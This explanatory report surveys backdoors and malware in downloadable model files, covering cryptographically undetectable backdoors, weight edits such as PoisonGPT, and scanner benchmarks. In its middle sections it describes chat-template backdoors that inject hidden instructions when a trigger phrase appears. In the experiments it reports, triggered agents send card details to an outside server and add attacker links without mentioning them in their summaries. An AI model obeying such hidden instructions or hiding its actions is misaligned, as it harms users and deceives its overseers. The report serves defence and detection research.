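The attacker follows this procedure on the client's data and tampers only with the random numbers. The attacker draws each g so that its product with a secret key vector is very close to a half-integer, such as 3.5. Adding the key to an input then shifts every cosine by an odd number of half turns, which reverses its sign. This flips the classifier's answer unless the original answer was nearly a tie.

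Telling these vectors apart from ordinary random ones would require solving continuous learning with errors (CLWE). Mathematicians have linked this problem to lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, where finding short vectors appears to be very hard. The proof assumes that at least one of two standard lattice problems has no efficient quantum algorithm. A similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron, relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, which involves finding a faint pattern that affects only a few of many variables.

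The Random Fourier Features backdoor has two weaknesses. Anyone who has both the original and changed versions of an input can subtract one from the other to recover the key. The key also gives its owner no real advantage, according to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), because an efficient attacker can find stronger adversarial inputs without it.

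### Whether the 2026 lattice results matter

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems much faster than any previously known algorithm when the inputs are very large. If it also solved the problems behind CLWE, the white-box proof for Random Fourier Features would lose its basis.

The algorithm attacks structured lattices. Unlike generic lattices, these have special algebraic properties that make encryption more efficient (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). The 2022 proof uses generic lattices. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, 2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, notes that Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on mainstream systems built from unstructured lattices, and that other results in the same release strengthen the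 theory behind those systems. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026), written shortly before the paper appeared, described generic lattice problems as "apparently still standing".

None of these assessments discusses machine-learning backdoors, and the title of Anthropic's paper also mentions "integral lattices", so their relevance to the backdoor has to be inferred. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) summarises a later proof that CLWE is hard if ordinary learning with errors is hard. Ordinary learning with errors is the problem of recovering a secret from many slightly wrong linear equations, and its generic form uses no special lattice structure. An efficient detector for the backdoor would therefore also solve generic learning with errors. That problem still appears to be hard, so on this evidence the 2022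 assumption still holds.

The signature-based result rests on an even safer assumption, only that one-way functions exist, so an attacker could use a signature scheme that isn't based on lattices.

### Extending the proofs, and answering them

People rarely download networks with one hidden layer and a random first layer, so later researchers have tried to cover more realistic models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) gives a white-box result for any training method, provided the model is obfuscated after training. Obfuscation scrambles a program while preserving what it computes. The result assumes that one-way functions exist, along with a powerful form of obfuscation that, as Bogdanov and colleagues point out, is far too inefficient for practical use. The honest model would also have to be obfuscated, and a team could refuse obfuscated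 models altogether.

Bogdanov and colleagues construct a backdoor for deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. The later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the network maps to almost the same output. It is statistically undetectable, so even an observer with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage, ε, in telling an honest model from a tampered one. If the honest model has 99% accuracy, the tampered one has at least 99% − ε.

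Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) come closest to ordinary practice in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, where they plant backdoors in pre-trained image classifiers by editing the weights. Under the sparse PCA assumption, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the result from a clean copy with random noise added to its weights. In their experiments on nine combinations of model and dataset, three existing detectors did little better than guessing. Someone with the original file could still see that the weights had changed, but not whether the change was noise or a backdoor.

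| Work | Models covered | What the observer may see | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Any | Outputs only | One-way functions |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | One hidden layer, random features | All weights | Lattice problems, or sparse PCA for ReLU networks |
| *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors* | Obfuscated networks and language models | All weights | One-way functions and strong obfuscation |
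| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | All weights | None for hiding the backdoor, lattice problems for keeping others from using it |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers | All weights | Sparse PCA |

Many attackers plant a backdoor by poisoning, which means adding examples with chosen labels to the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if the trigger rule enters the model only through poisoned labels, a defender can reconstruct it. The training procedure learned the rule from labelled examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. In experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor was both effective and impossible for the defender to recover.

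However, the defender needs a representative set of triggered inputs, and someone inspecting an unfamiliar download normally has none. The proof also does not cover attackers who edit weights directly or manipulate the randomness of training, as in the constructions above.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a user can sometimes provably weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it. This depends on the task's true answers having a suitable mathematical structure, which some tasks lack. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies a setting where the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. In that setting, no efficient algorithm can defend any class of functions rich enough to support obfuscation.

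These theorems rule out any general guarantee that a model has no backdoor just because an inspector studied its weights and found none. They do not show that every backdoor in a downloaded language model is invisible, since most of the proofs concern unusual architectures and a careless attacker may leave obvious traces.

### Why no file analyser can be perfect

Code in a model file presents a different obstacle. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A similar argument applies to harmful actions. Suppose a line that deletes the user's files is added to the end of a harmless program. The new program does harm only if it eventually reaches that line, which happens only if the original program finishes. A perfect detector of harm could therefore tell whether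 any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

No scanner can be right about every model file that can carry an arbitrary program, such as a pickle or a Python script.

Rice's theorem still allows useful scanners. A scanner may answer "unknown", or it may reject every file that it cannot show to be harmless. The second policy can in principle catch every malicious file, but it also rejects some harmless ones. Experiments are needed to measure how often actual scanners miss malicious files or reject harmless ones.

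Restricting what a file may contain avoids the problem. A Safetensors file contains no program, so a tool that checks it does not have to predict what a program will do. The check always finishes, and it can determine exactly whether the file follows the format.

A valid Safetensors file can still contain weights with a backdoor. A fixed network with inputs of limited length has a finite number of possible inputs, so an inspector could in theory try them all, and Rice's theorem does not rule out inspection. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of just ten tokens. The inspector would need a shortcut, and the cryptographic results show that for some models no efficient one exists.

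### What benchmarks do detect

Benchmarks are good at finding faults that affect many inputs. For example, a file may contain a smaller or older model than the one described, weights that were rounded too coarsely or partly damaged during conversion, or the wrong chat template. If a model should score 80% on a 14,000-item test but scores 75%, the gap is about fifteen standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. On a 200-item test, the standard error is 2.8 points, so the same gap could easily be due to chance.

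For these faults, the likelihood ratio is far from 1 because a much weaker model will almost never reach the expected score. A good score is therefore strong evidence that the file contains the promised model or one about as capable.

Benchmarks can also detect tampering that lowers accuracy. The backdoored image classifiers of Choudhary and colleagues were 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals. With 10,000 test images and an original accuracy of 90%, even the smallest of those drops would be five standard errors. To notice the drop, an evaluator would need to know the original's accuracy on the same test, and could not tell from a low score alone whether the cause was a backdoor or a bad conversion.

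## Experiments with tampered models that keep their benchmark scores

An attacker can tamper with a model file without reducing the model's accuracy by leaving the weights unchanged. Fogel and colleagues demonstrated this by changing only the chat template in the GGUF files of eighteen language models. Other researchers have altered a single fact in a model's weights, stored malware in the weights, or built TensorFlow models that read the user's files during inference. Detecting each of these changes requires a different check.

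### Chat templates that wait for a phrase

The altered template produced the same text as the original unless the user's latest message contained a trigger phrase, in which case it put the attacker's instructions first. The change added fewer than ten lines to templates that can be hundreds of lines long. The trigger was a short, polite request that people might naturally add to a question, so users could activate it without the attacker's help.

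The models came from seven families and had between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each answered 500 questions from SQuAD, a set of factual questions about Wikipedia articles, under four conditions: with the original or the altered template, and with or without the trigger phrase. When the trigger fired, the hidden instructions directed the model to give plausible but wrong answers.

Average accuracy fell from 89.6% with the original template and no phrase to 14.8% with the altered template and the phrase. One model named Sydney as the capital of Australia, in the same confident style as its correct answers. The table shows six of the eighteen models. Its third column gives the larger of two shifts, one from adding only the phrase and one from changing only the template.

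| Model | Accuracy with neither change | Larger shift from one change | Accuracy with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.8% | 2.4 points | 19.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.2% | 0.6 points | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 90.4% | 3.6 points | 2.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.0% | 3.0 points | 67.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 75.8% | 6.0 points | 4.4% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 95.2% | 0.2 points | 6.6% |

Fogel and colleagues put the average shift at 1.7 points, although the larger shifts in their model-by-model results average 2.1. They regard these shifts as negligible, but 6 points for GPT-OSS looks like a real loss. The altered template is probably not the cause. Without the phrase, it gives the model exactly the same text as the original template, and the researchers set the models to pick the most likely next token every time. The answers should therefore be the same for both files, and so should the score on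 any benchmark whose questions don't contain the phrase. The phrase itself, however, changes the wording of the question even under the original template.

Stronger models were often easier to exploit. In the Llama family, accuracy under attack fell steadily with size, from 19.2% for the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.2% for the 70-billion one. Fogel and colleagues suggest, without claiming proof, that this is because models that follow instructions more faithfully also follow hidden ones more faithfully. Choosing the model with the best benchmark score would not have protected a user from this attack.

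In a second test, the hidden instructions were to include a web address chosen by the attacker. The models almost never included it without the trigger. With the trigger, they gave a visible link in about 90% of answers, a link hidden in a comment in 81%, and an encoded link in 67%. The researchers also ran three of the models on four inference engines (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang), which are programs that load and run a model file. Attack success on the other three engines differed from that on llama.cpp by less than 5% on average. Changing engines does not prevent the attack because all four run the template before the model receives any text.

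*BadTemplate* (2026) reports tests of a similar attack on six open and three closed models, using five datasets, so the weakness does not depend on one team's templates.

### Agents that follow a hidden instruction

An agent, a language model that uses tools such as a browser or an email account, can act on hidden instructions as well as give wrong answers. Fogel and colleagues ran 3,868 agent episodes on two benchmarks. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, office work, Slack and travel, agents using the triggered template achieved the attacker's goal in 60.9% of runs with Mistral-8B, 68.9% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19.2% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. Qwen3-8B often ran out of room for its answer while still reasoning, so its lower rate is not evidence that it is safer.

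Results varied more on the other benchmark, Agent Security Bench. Mistral-8B used the attacker's tool in 83.0% of triggered runs. GPT-OSS-20B did so in 33.5%, but it also chose that tool in 17.2% of runs with the original template and no trigger, so the attack explains only part of the 33.5%.

The defences built into these benchmarks barely helped. Most of them mark text from documents, web pages or tools so that the model treats it as data, but the altered template puts its instructions at the top of the prompt, where the operator's instructions belong. One defence reduced Mistral-8B's rate to 36.2% but also stopped the agent from completing any of its legitimate tasks.

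Two small demonstrations used real agent software. In all four triggered runs, a shopping agent sent a fictional customer's card details to the researchers' own server, then completed the purchase as usual. A coding agent added a link to an attacker's script to a web application and did not mention it in its summary. Neither agent did anything unusual in runs without a trigger.

Fogel and colleagues also uploaded several altered files to Hugging Face, whose scanners look for known malware, unsafe pickle content and other dangerous code. The scanners flagged none of them. The published evidence is a screenshot for one model, but the result is unsurprising because the altered templates contained only ordinary template code. The researchers then removed the files. When they reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face decided it was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes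 software for running models locally, replied that users were responsible for the models they download.

### Could someone read every template?

Reading the template or comparing it with the original developer's version would have exposed the change. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that extracts the templates from two GGUF files and shows the lines that differ. They doubt that this would work at scale, because organisations often customise templates for good reasons and every customised template would look suspicious. They suggest searching instead for code that goes through the messages, tests the user's text for a fixed phrase and then adds a system instruction. This search would have flagged both poisoned files they considered, but a careful attacker could disguise the pattern. They did not measure how many harmless templates either method would flag.

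They counted only 3,130 distinct templates in the more than 1.8 million GGUF files that Hugging Face hosted in April 2026, across about 180,000 repositories. At 15 minutes per template, one person could read them all in about 780 hours, or 20 working weeks, which is a manageable amount of work for a hub.

The hub could then keep a list of cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints that change if the text changes) for approved templates. Nobody would need to reread a template whose hash was on the list, and an attacker's modified version would go to a reviewer because its hash would not be. This also answers much of the objection about customised templates, because harmless variants could be added to the list once someone had read them, whereas comparing uploads with one official version would flag every variant.

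It is unclear how quickly new templates appear, or how reliably a tired reviewer would spot ten extra lines among several hundred. An approved template could also be the wrong one for a particular model, which would make its answers worse. Fogel and colleagues leave the question of whether auditing a whole hub is practical to future work. An individual team has a much easier task because it needs to read only the template it is about to use.

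### PoisonGPT and the search for edited facts

An early demonstration changed the weights instead. In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin, in *PoisonGPT*, described how they made the open model GPT-J-6B answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. They worked at Mithril Security, a company developing a tool to prove where models come from. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes one weight matrix W by adding the product of a column of numbers u and a row of numbers vᵀ:

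W′ = W + uvᵀ

The company uploaded the result under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made the original. According to the AI Incident Database, the page warned visitors that it was not the real EleutherAI but did not mention the false fact. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the company revealed what it had done.

Huynh and Hardouin wrote that standard benchmarks would not detect the edit, but they reported only one result, a 0.1% difference in accuracy between the original and edited models on ToxiGen. ToxiGen tests whether a model recognises toxic statements about minority groups, which is unrelated to the moon landing. The result shows that the edit did little damage elsewhere, at least on that test. Unlike the altered templates, PoisonGPT had no secret trigger, so anyone who asked about the first man on the moon could see the error. Comparing the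 weights with EleutherAI's original file would also have revealed the changed matrix.

Researchers can find some edits of this kind without the original model. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, trained part of a model on 600 edited matrices, each paired with the false answer it encoded. In GPT-J-6B, the method recovered the false answer for 97.6% of new edits, and for 94.4% when the edits changed types of fact absent from the training examples. An inspector would need to prepare such examples for each model and know which matrix to examine.

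Their method for undoing an edit needs no training. It splits the edited matrix into simple parts, ordered from strongest to weakest:

W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

The edit tends to dominate the strongest parts because it has to override what the model had already learned. Removing the first 14 parts restored GPT-J-6B's original next word in 80% of cases, while the best result for the newer Qwen2.5-7B was 62.9%. Youssef and colleagues also found that removing these parts disturbs edited models more than unedited ones. On unrelated text, the edited GPT-J-6B produced an average of 2.46 different continuations as they removed more parts, compared with 1.37 for the unedited model. This difference could help an inspector spot edited models, but averages do not show how often the test would misjudge a single model.

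Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found that edits made with ROME and a related method, MEMIT, depend on a common set of weights, whichever fact they change, so such edits may be recognisable. Switching off a fixed selection of those weights reversed over 70% of edits that the researchers had not used to choose the selection.

### Finding a backdoor in the weights

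Backdoors are harder to find when an attacker plants them by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further. Harmless fine-tuning also changes many weights, so an inspector has to work out what the changes do.

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) provides the most useful measurement because it includes hundreds of clean models. A script subtracts the weights of a trusted base model from those of the fine-tuned version, works out which tokens the difference affects most, and lists them on one page. A language model then compares this page with a description of what the fine-tuning should have changed. The test backdoor made a small code-writing model, Gemma 3 270M, send web requests to the wrong address when the trigger appeared. The method flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, a false-positive rate of 2.2%.

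The method, however, missed all 12 backdoors that altered a single character of the address and all 48 in LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that people share separately from the main model. Bulut did not test the method against an attacker who knew about it.

A simpler check did better. It ran the base and fine-tuned models on six ordinary tasks and listed the tokens that fine-tuning had made more likely. Given this list, the same language model flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters, even though the tasks did not contain the trigger. A benchmark that scores only final answers would miss this evidence, because a token can become more likely without appearing in the output.

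In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) told poisoned adapters from clean ones with 100% accuracy on three model families, using only the weights. Unlike Bulut's method, their detector learned from labelled examples of both kinds of adapter, which an inspector may not have for a new kind of attack.

Some methods try to recover the trigger itself. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports identifying part of the trigger from the weights in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. Training designed to defeat the test kept the trigger from ranking first overall, but traces of it remained in the weights.

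Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that runs the model. Backdoored models tend to memorise the attacker's training examples, so the scanner prompts the model to reproduce fragments of its training data and tests them as possible triggers. Microsoft reports a low false-positive rate on models of up to 14 billion parameters, but the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the underlying idea on a backdoor about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt related to the backdoor. This suggests that some models reveal very little, although it did not test Microsoft's full scanner.

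Very small changes to a model's weights can also hide a backdoor. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, planted one in the model Phi-2 by changing about 0.0002% of its weights, or roughly 5,600 numbers. On eight test prompts, the model's first choice for the next token stayed the same at every position checked. This suggests that a benchmark score would hardly change, though a benchmark contains far more than eight prompts. Comparing the weights with the originals clearly exposed the change. In a separate test, Tanveer's scanner, which can work without the original weights, correctly labelled four of five backdoored models. It labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models.

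The inspector's best protection against altered weights is therefore a trusted original to compare the file with. The comparison shows exactly which weights changed. Any difference is a reason to reject a file that should be an exact copy, but if the model was fine-tuned or quantised, the inspector still has to explain the differences. Without an original, no known check can reliably rule out a backdoor.

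### EvilModel: weights as a hiding place

Weights can also carry data unrelated to the model's task. Wang, Liu and Cui (2021), in *EvilModel*, replaced the weights of some artificial neurons with pieces of real malware, stored as numbers of a plausible size. In their main test, a 178 MB AlexNet image classifier could hold 36.9 MB of malware and, after brief retraining, lose no more than one percentage point of accuracy. None of the 58 antivirus engines that scanned the altered files flagged them.

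Smaller models could hold less malware without losing accuracy. The 548 MB VGG19 model kept its accuracy of 74.2% with 12.8 MB of malware. The 13.6 MB MobileNet model fell from 71.9% to 39.7% with 3.4 MB of malware and to 0.1% with 7.1 MB. A benchmark would easily have revealed the tampering in those two MobileNet files, but not in the VGG19 file.

Other code on the victim's computer has to extract the malware and run it, as with a program stored after the last tensor of a GGUF file. The method therefore hides malware from scanners but does not give an attacker a way into the computer. Wang and colleagues recommend checking the file's integrity, which in practice means comparing it with a trusted original. They also note that fine-tuning, pruning or compressing a model can destroy the hidden program, because each changes the numbers that store it.

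*Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023) used a simpler method to hide data than earlier work. It overwrote only the least significant bits of the weights, without first looking for unimportant neurons, and still stored large amounts of data in every model tested. Hitaj, Pagnotta and colleagues continued the research on malware in deep-learning models in *Do You Trust Your Model?* (2025).

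### TensorFlow operations that reach the computer

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *My model is malware to you*, searched TensorFlow 2.15.0 for functions that developers can save as part of a model and found 1,083. They used 20 of these, and no separate program, to build four attacks that could leak a file, reveal the user's internet address, run code or give an attacker remote access. Hugging Face, TensorFlow Hub and ModelScan, a scanner for model files, detected none of the attacks.

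These attacks run during inference, so a benchmark evaluation would trigger them on the evaluator's computer without necessarily changing the score. In a follow-up, *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, Nabeel and Starov (2026) built a small model that leaked a file and still returned its normal prediction.

Listing the operations in the graph would expose these attacks, but only to an inspector who knows what each operation can do. *TFLOW-MALOPS*, a guide by the security company JFrog to one kind of malicious model, covers TensorFlow's standard operations for reading and writing files, which a scanner can recognise by name. Nabeel and Starov explain that other operations, such as those meant for debugging or printing, can also access files or the network. They propose a second check in which a language model examines what the operations could do. An allowlist might be simpler for many models,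 since an image classifier has little reason to use anything besides mathematical operations. The monitor built by Digregorio and colleagues instead detected all four of Zhu's attacks as they ran.

An allowlist would not catch every altered graph. *Persistent Backdoors* (Ring and Divyanshu, 2025) describes ShadowLogic, a technique that plants a backdoor in the graph. Such a backdoor can change the model's answers without accessing files or the network. Comparing the graph with the original would show the added operations.

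### What laboratory attacks leave open

These experiments show what happens once someone uses a tampered file, but not how many such files exist or how many people download them, because the researchers made the files themselves. Düzgün (2026) reports in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that attackers have since used altered templates against real users, though laboratory success rates cannot predict how common such attacks will become.

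A detector's usefulness also depends on how common backdoored models are. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 fine-tuned models contain a backdoor, and that Bulut's method performs as well on all 100,000 as it did in the test. It would flag about 85 of the backdoored models and nearly 2,200 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 27 would be correct. Altered templates are easier to count, because people can read the suspicious ones and determine whether they are malicious. For altered weights, someone would have to investigate thousands of false alarms without a reliable way to rule them out, so a lack of confirmed cases would be weak evidence that a hub has few backdoored models.

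## Laboratory tests of static scanners

Malicious code is easier to look for than a backdoor in the weights, because code that runs on loading has to appear in the file as instructions. A static scanner reads those instructions without loading the file and reports any that look dangerous. Researchers have tested four open-source scanners for pickle files: PickleScan, ModelScan, ModelAudit and Fickling. The test results differ widely, sometimes even for the same scanner, partly because the researchers used different test files and definitions of "malicious".

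### From file to verdict

A simple scanner works in five steps:

1. It finds the pickle programs in the file or archive.
2. It lists the instructions in each program without executing them.
3. It collects the names of the functions and classes that the program imports.
4. It compares these names with a denylist of dangerous functions, an allowlist of harmless ones, or both.
5. It gives a verdict, such as "safe", "suspicious" or "unsafe".

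A scanner would collect one name, `len`, from the 29-byte program that counts the letters in "model". A denylist scanner would pass the file because nobody would list a harmless function like `len`. An allowlist scanner would flag the file unless its list included `len`.

According to Qin and colleagues, ModelScan relies mainly on a denylist, Fickling on an allowlist, and PickleScan on both. A denylist misses any dangerous function left off the list. Trail of Bits, the security company that makes Fickling, argues in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* that a complete denylist would have to cover virtually every Python library. The company therefore allows an import only if it cannot run code, read or change parts of other objects, reach further Python objects, or start another round of loading. An allowlist this strict also blocks harmless models that use `getattr` or an unfamiliar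 library.

Research on evasion, including *The Art of Hide and Seek*, shows that scanners' lists are incomplete and that scanners do not read files exactly as the frameworks do.

### Following what a program does with a function

A scanner can get more information by analyzing how the program uses each import. Fickling has its own version of the pickle machine, which processes the instructions as symbols without calling the functions they name. According to Trail of Bits' documentation, *Fickling*, the tool turns a pickle program into readable Python code and can flag oddities, such as a value that the program computes but never uses. But Qin and colleagues found that Fickling's verdicts still depend mainly on import names.

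Their own scanner, DITTO, lets the framework's normal loader find the pickle programs, then takes over just before the pickle machine would run them. This avoids the risk of searching an archive differently from the framework. DITTO then emulates the stack, carrying out routine instructions but recording each potentially dangerous import, call or alteration as a symbol linked to its inputs. If `len` were not on DITTO's allowlist, the emulated stack for the letter-counting program would hold "the result of calling `len` on 'model'" instead of the number 5.

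DITTO shortens a full trace by starting from the potentially dangerous steps, following the links back to everything they depend on, and discarding the rest. On average, this reduced the trace from 2,995 steps to 404. For one malicious model on Hugging Face, it reduced 258 steps to two, which import a function that runs text as Python code and call it on text supplied by the attacker.

A language model then checks from the shortened trace whether the program is only rebuilding a model. It can, for example, recognise the harmless use of `getattr` in YOLO models. DITTO uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash by default, and Qin and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite.

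A cheaper approach ignores function names altogether. Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026), in *SafePickle*, describe classifiers trained on how often each instruction occurs in a file:

frequency of instruction i = number of times i occurs ÷ total number of instructions

The letter-counting program uses seven different instructions once each, so each has a frequency of 1/7. The frequencies would be the same if the program called a dangerous function instead of `len`. The method can therefore work only if malicious files tend to have a different mix of instructions from ordinary models. Ohayon and colleagues do not settle how well it would work against attackers who deliberately change that mix.

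### The scanners on Hugging Face

Hugging Face scans every file in a repository each time someone commits a change, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. It currently uses or displays results from several tools:

- ClamAV is a general antivirus engine. Cisco, which develops it, says that it can now also detect loading risks in common model formats such as `.pt` and `.pkl`.
- PickleScan examines pickle files. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that the hub also displays the list of imports, so users can check it themselves.
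- Guardian, a scanner from the company Protect AI, compares files with a catalogue of known threats to particular frameworks. Protect AI also makes ModelScan, but test results for ModelScan do not necessarily apply to Guardian.
- JFrog's scanner parses any code it finds in a model and looks for harmful use. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* says that JFrog designed it to reduce false alarms.
- VirusTotal combines results from many antivirus engines. Hugging Face began showing these results in 2025, as reported in Neowin's *Open-source AI platform taps VirusTotal to ensure safety of downloads*.

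A separate tool searches for passwords and access keys that people have uploaded by mistake.

Agreement among these scanners is weaker evidence than it appears, because their results may not be independent. VirusTotal (2025) said it was adding support for PickleScan and ModelScan, so some of its results may come from the same lists of functions that other tools on the page already use. A file with no malware badge is not necessarily clean, because its scan may still be in progress or may have failed.

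### Measuring errors and missing verdicts

A scanner makes a false positive when it flags a harmless file and a false negative when it passes a malicious one. Researchers often combine both errors in one number, the F1 score. If TP is the number of malicious files the scanner flags, FP the number of false positives and FN the number of false negatives, then

F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

The score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged files that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious files that the scanner flags). It ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means no errors.

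The tests below calculate F1 only from files on which the scanner reached a verdict. A scanner that reached no verdict on 90 files out of 100 and correctly judged the other ten, at least one of them malicious, would have a perfect F1 score. Its decision coverage, the share of all files that received a verdict, would be only 10%.

Researchers also have to decide what "malicious" means. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a file does from what its instructions could do, and counts a file as malicious only if it carries out a harmful action. A cautious scanner may flag any file with instructions that could run code, and this warning can be useful even when the file is harmless.

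An example in *Open Sourcing ModelAudit*, by the scanner's maker, Promptfoo, shows how much this choice matters. ModelAudit reported a critical problem in a small character-recognition model because the file creates an object of a custom class. ModelScan, JFrog and VirusTotal reported no issue. A pickle file contains the name of such a class but not its code, so the warning concerns what creating the object might do. Promptfoo presents the case as a success for its scanner, but under Lan and colleagues' definition it would be a false positive unless the class did something harmful.

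### A perfect score on half the files

Lan and colleagues built 170 pickle and PyTorch files and grouped them into 145 families so that renamed copies of one file would not count as separate evidence. Seventy families were malicious, 65 were harmless, and the other ten contained deliberately damaged files that the researchers did not label. They ran ModelScan 0.8.6, ModelAudit 0.2.52 and Fickling 0.1.12 on every file.

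The table covers the 135 labelled families. The F1 scores for Fickling and ModelAudit follow from the published counts.

| Scanner | Families with a verdict | Malicious: flagged / no verdict | Harmless: flagged / no verdict | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 67 (49.6%) | 22 / 48 | 0 / 20 | 1.00 |
| Fickling | 110 (81.5%) | 60 / 10 | 50 / 15 | 0.71 |
| ModelAudit | 135 (100%) | 70 / 0 | 60 / 0 | 0.70 |

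Every verdict ModelScan returned was correct, but it returned one for fewer than a third of the malicious families. Each run could take up to 60 seconds, and 95% finished within about 16 seconds, so the time limit does not explain most of the missing verdicts.

If a team accepts files on which ModelScan gives no verdict, 48 of the 70 malicious families get through. If it rejects them, it blocks all 70, along with 20 of the 65 harmless families. On these files, rejecting them would have worked much better than relying on ModelAudit, which also caught every malicious family but flagged 60 harmless ones.

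ModelAudit's alarms carried almost no information in this test. Of the labelled families it flagged, 54% were malicious, compared with 52% of all labelled families. Flagging every family would have given an F1 of 0.68, barely below ModelAudit's 0.70. Its clean verdicts were rare but more useful than its alarms, since all five families it passed were harmless.

Fickling flagged every family on which it reached a verdict, including 50 harmless ones, so its alarms do not show that it can recognise malicious files. That includes its alarms on the 48 malicious families that ModelScan had failed to analyse. Lan and colleagues point out that Fickling and ModelAudit each flagged all 48, and they suggest using a second scanner as a fallback. Combining the scanners so that any one alarm rejected a file caught the same 70 malicious families and raised the same 60 false alarms as ModelAudit alone.

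The false alarms all occurred because the harmless families contained custom Python objects, which need some of the same instructions as an attack. Lan and colleagues built the files themselves, so neither the proportion with such objects nor the false-positive rates reflect what people download. The test is better evidence that F1 can conceal missing verdicts.

In *Detecting AI Pickling*, Nice (2026) tested Fickling, ModelScan, PickleScan and the listings from Python's `pickletools` module, and also found that some tools flagged too many harmless models while others missed malicious files in particular formats. Nice concluded that organisations should not rely on any single tool to decide which models to admit.

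### DITTO on real models

Qin and colleagues tested scanners mostly on real models. Their benchmark, PickleBench, contains 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. Most come from popular Hugging Face repositories, and others from the test collection for PickleBall, a restricted loader. The researchers also built nine malicious files. They checked the labels and removed one file labeled malicious after finding that it did nothing harmful.

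The PickleBench in *ShadowPickle* (2026) is a different benchmark with the same name, built by inserting known payloads into 1,000 harmless Hugging Face models. All PickleBench results below come from Qin and colleagues' version.

| Scanner | Decision coverage | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | F1 | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 0.966 | 4.2 |
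| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.776 | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.382 | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.147 | 0.25 |

ModelScan's false-negative rate again understates how many malicious files it failed to catch, because the rate excludes files that got no verdict. ModelScan passed seven malicious files as safe, which is 8.4% of the malicious files it judged. That percentage implies that it judged 83 of the 92 malicious files and gave no verdict on the other nine, so it caught 76, or 83% of the total.

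PickleScan missed none of the malicious files it returned a result for, but it raised many false alarms. In an earlier, smaller comparison, it flagged 177 of 706 harmless files. Hugging Face had already labelled 21 of the 706 unsafe, mostly YOLO models that use `getattr`, and all three older scanners flagged all 21. Without them, PickleScan's false-positive rate was still 22.8%.

DITTO did much better on both kinds of error, but its results depend heavily on the language model that reads the trace. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no errors. With GPT-4.1-nano, it raised only three false alarms but missed 24 malicious files. Qin and colleagues explain that the missed files were demonstrations, such as files that run a command to print a message, rather than damaging attacks. GPT-4.1-nano may therefore have applied a narrower definition of "malicious", but a file that can run a harmless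 command could just as easily run a destructive one.

When Qin and colleagues gave the default model the full trace instead of the shortened one, false alarms rose from seven to 50 and the F1 score fell to 0.785. DITTO also failed to finish its analysis of eight files.

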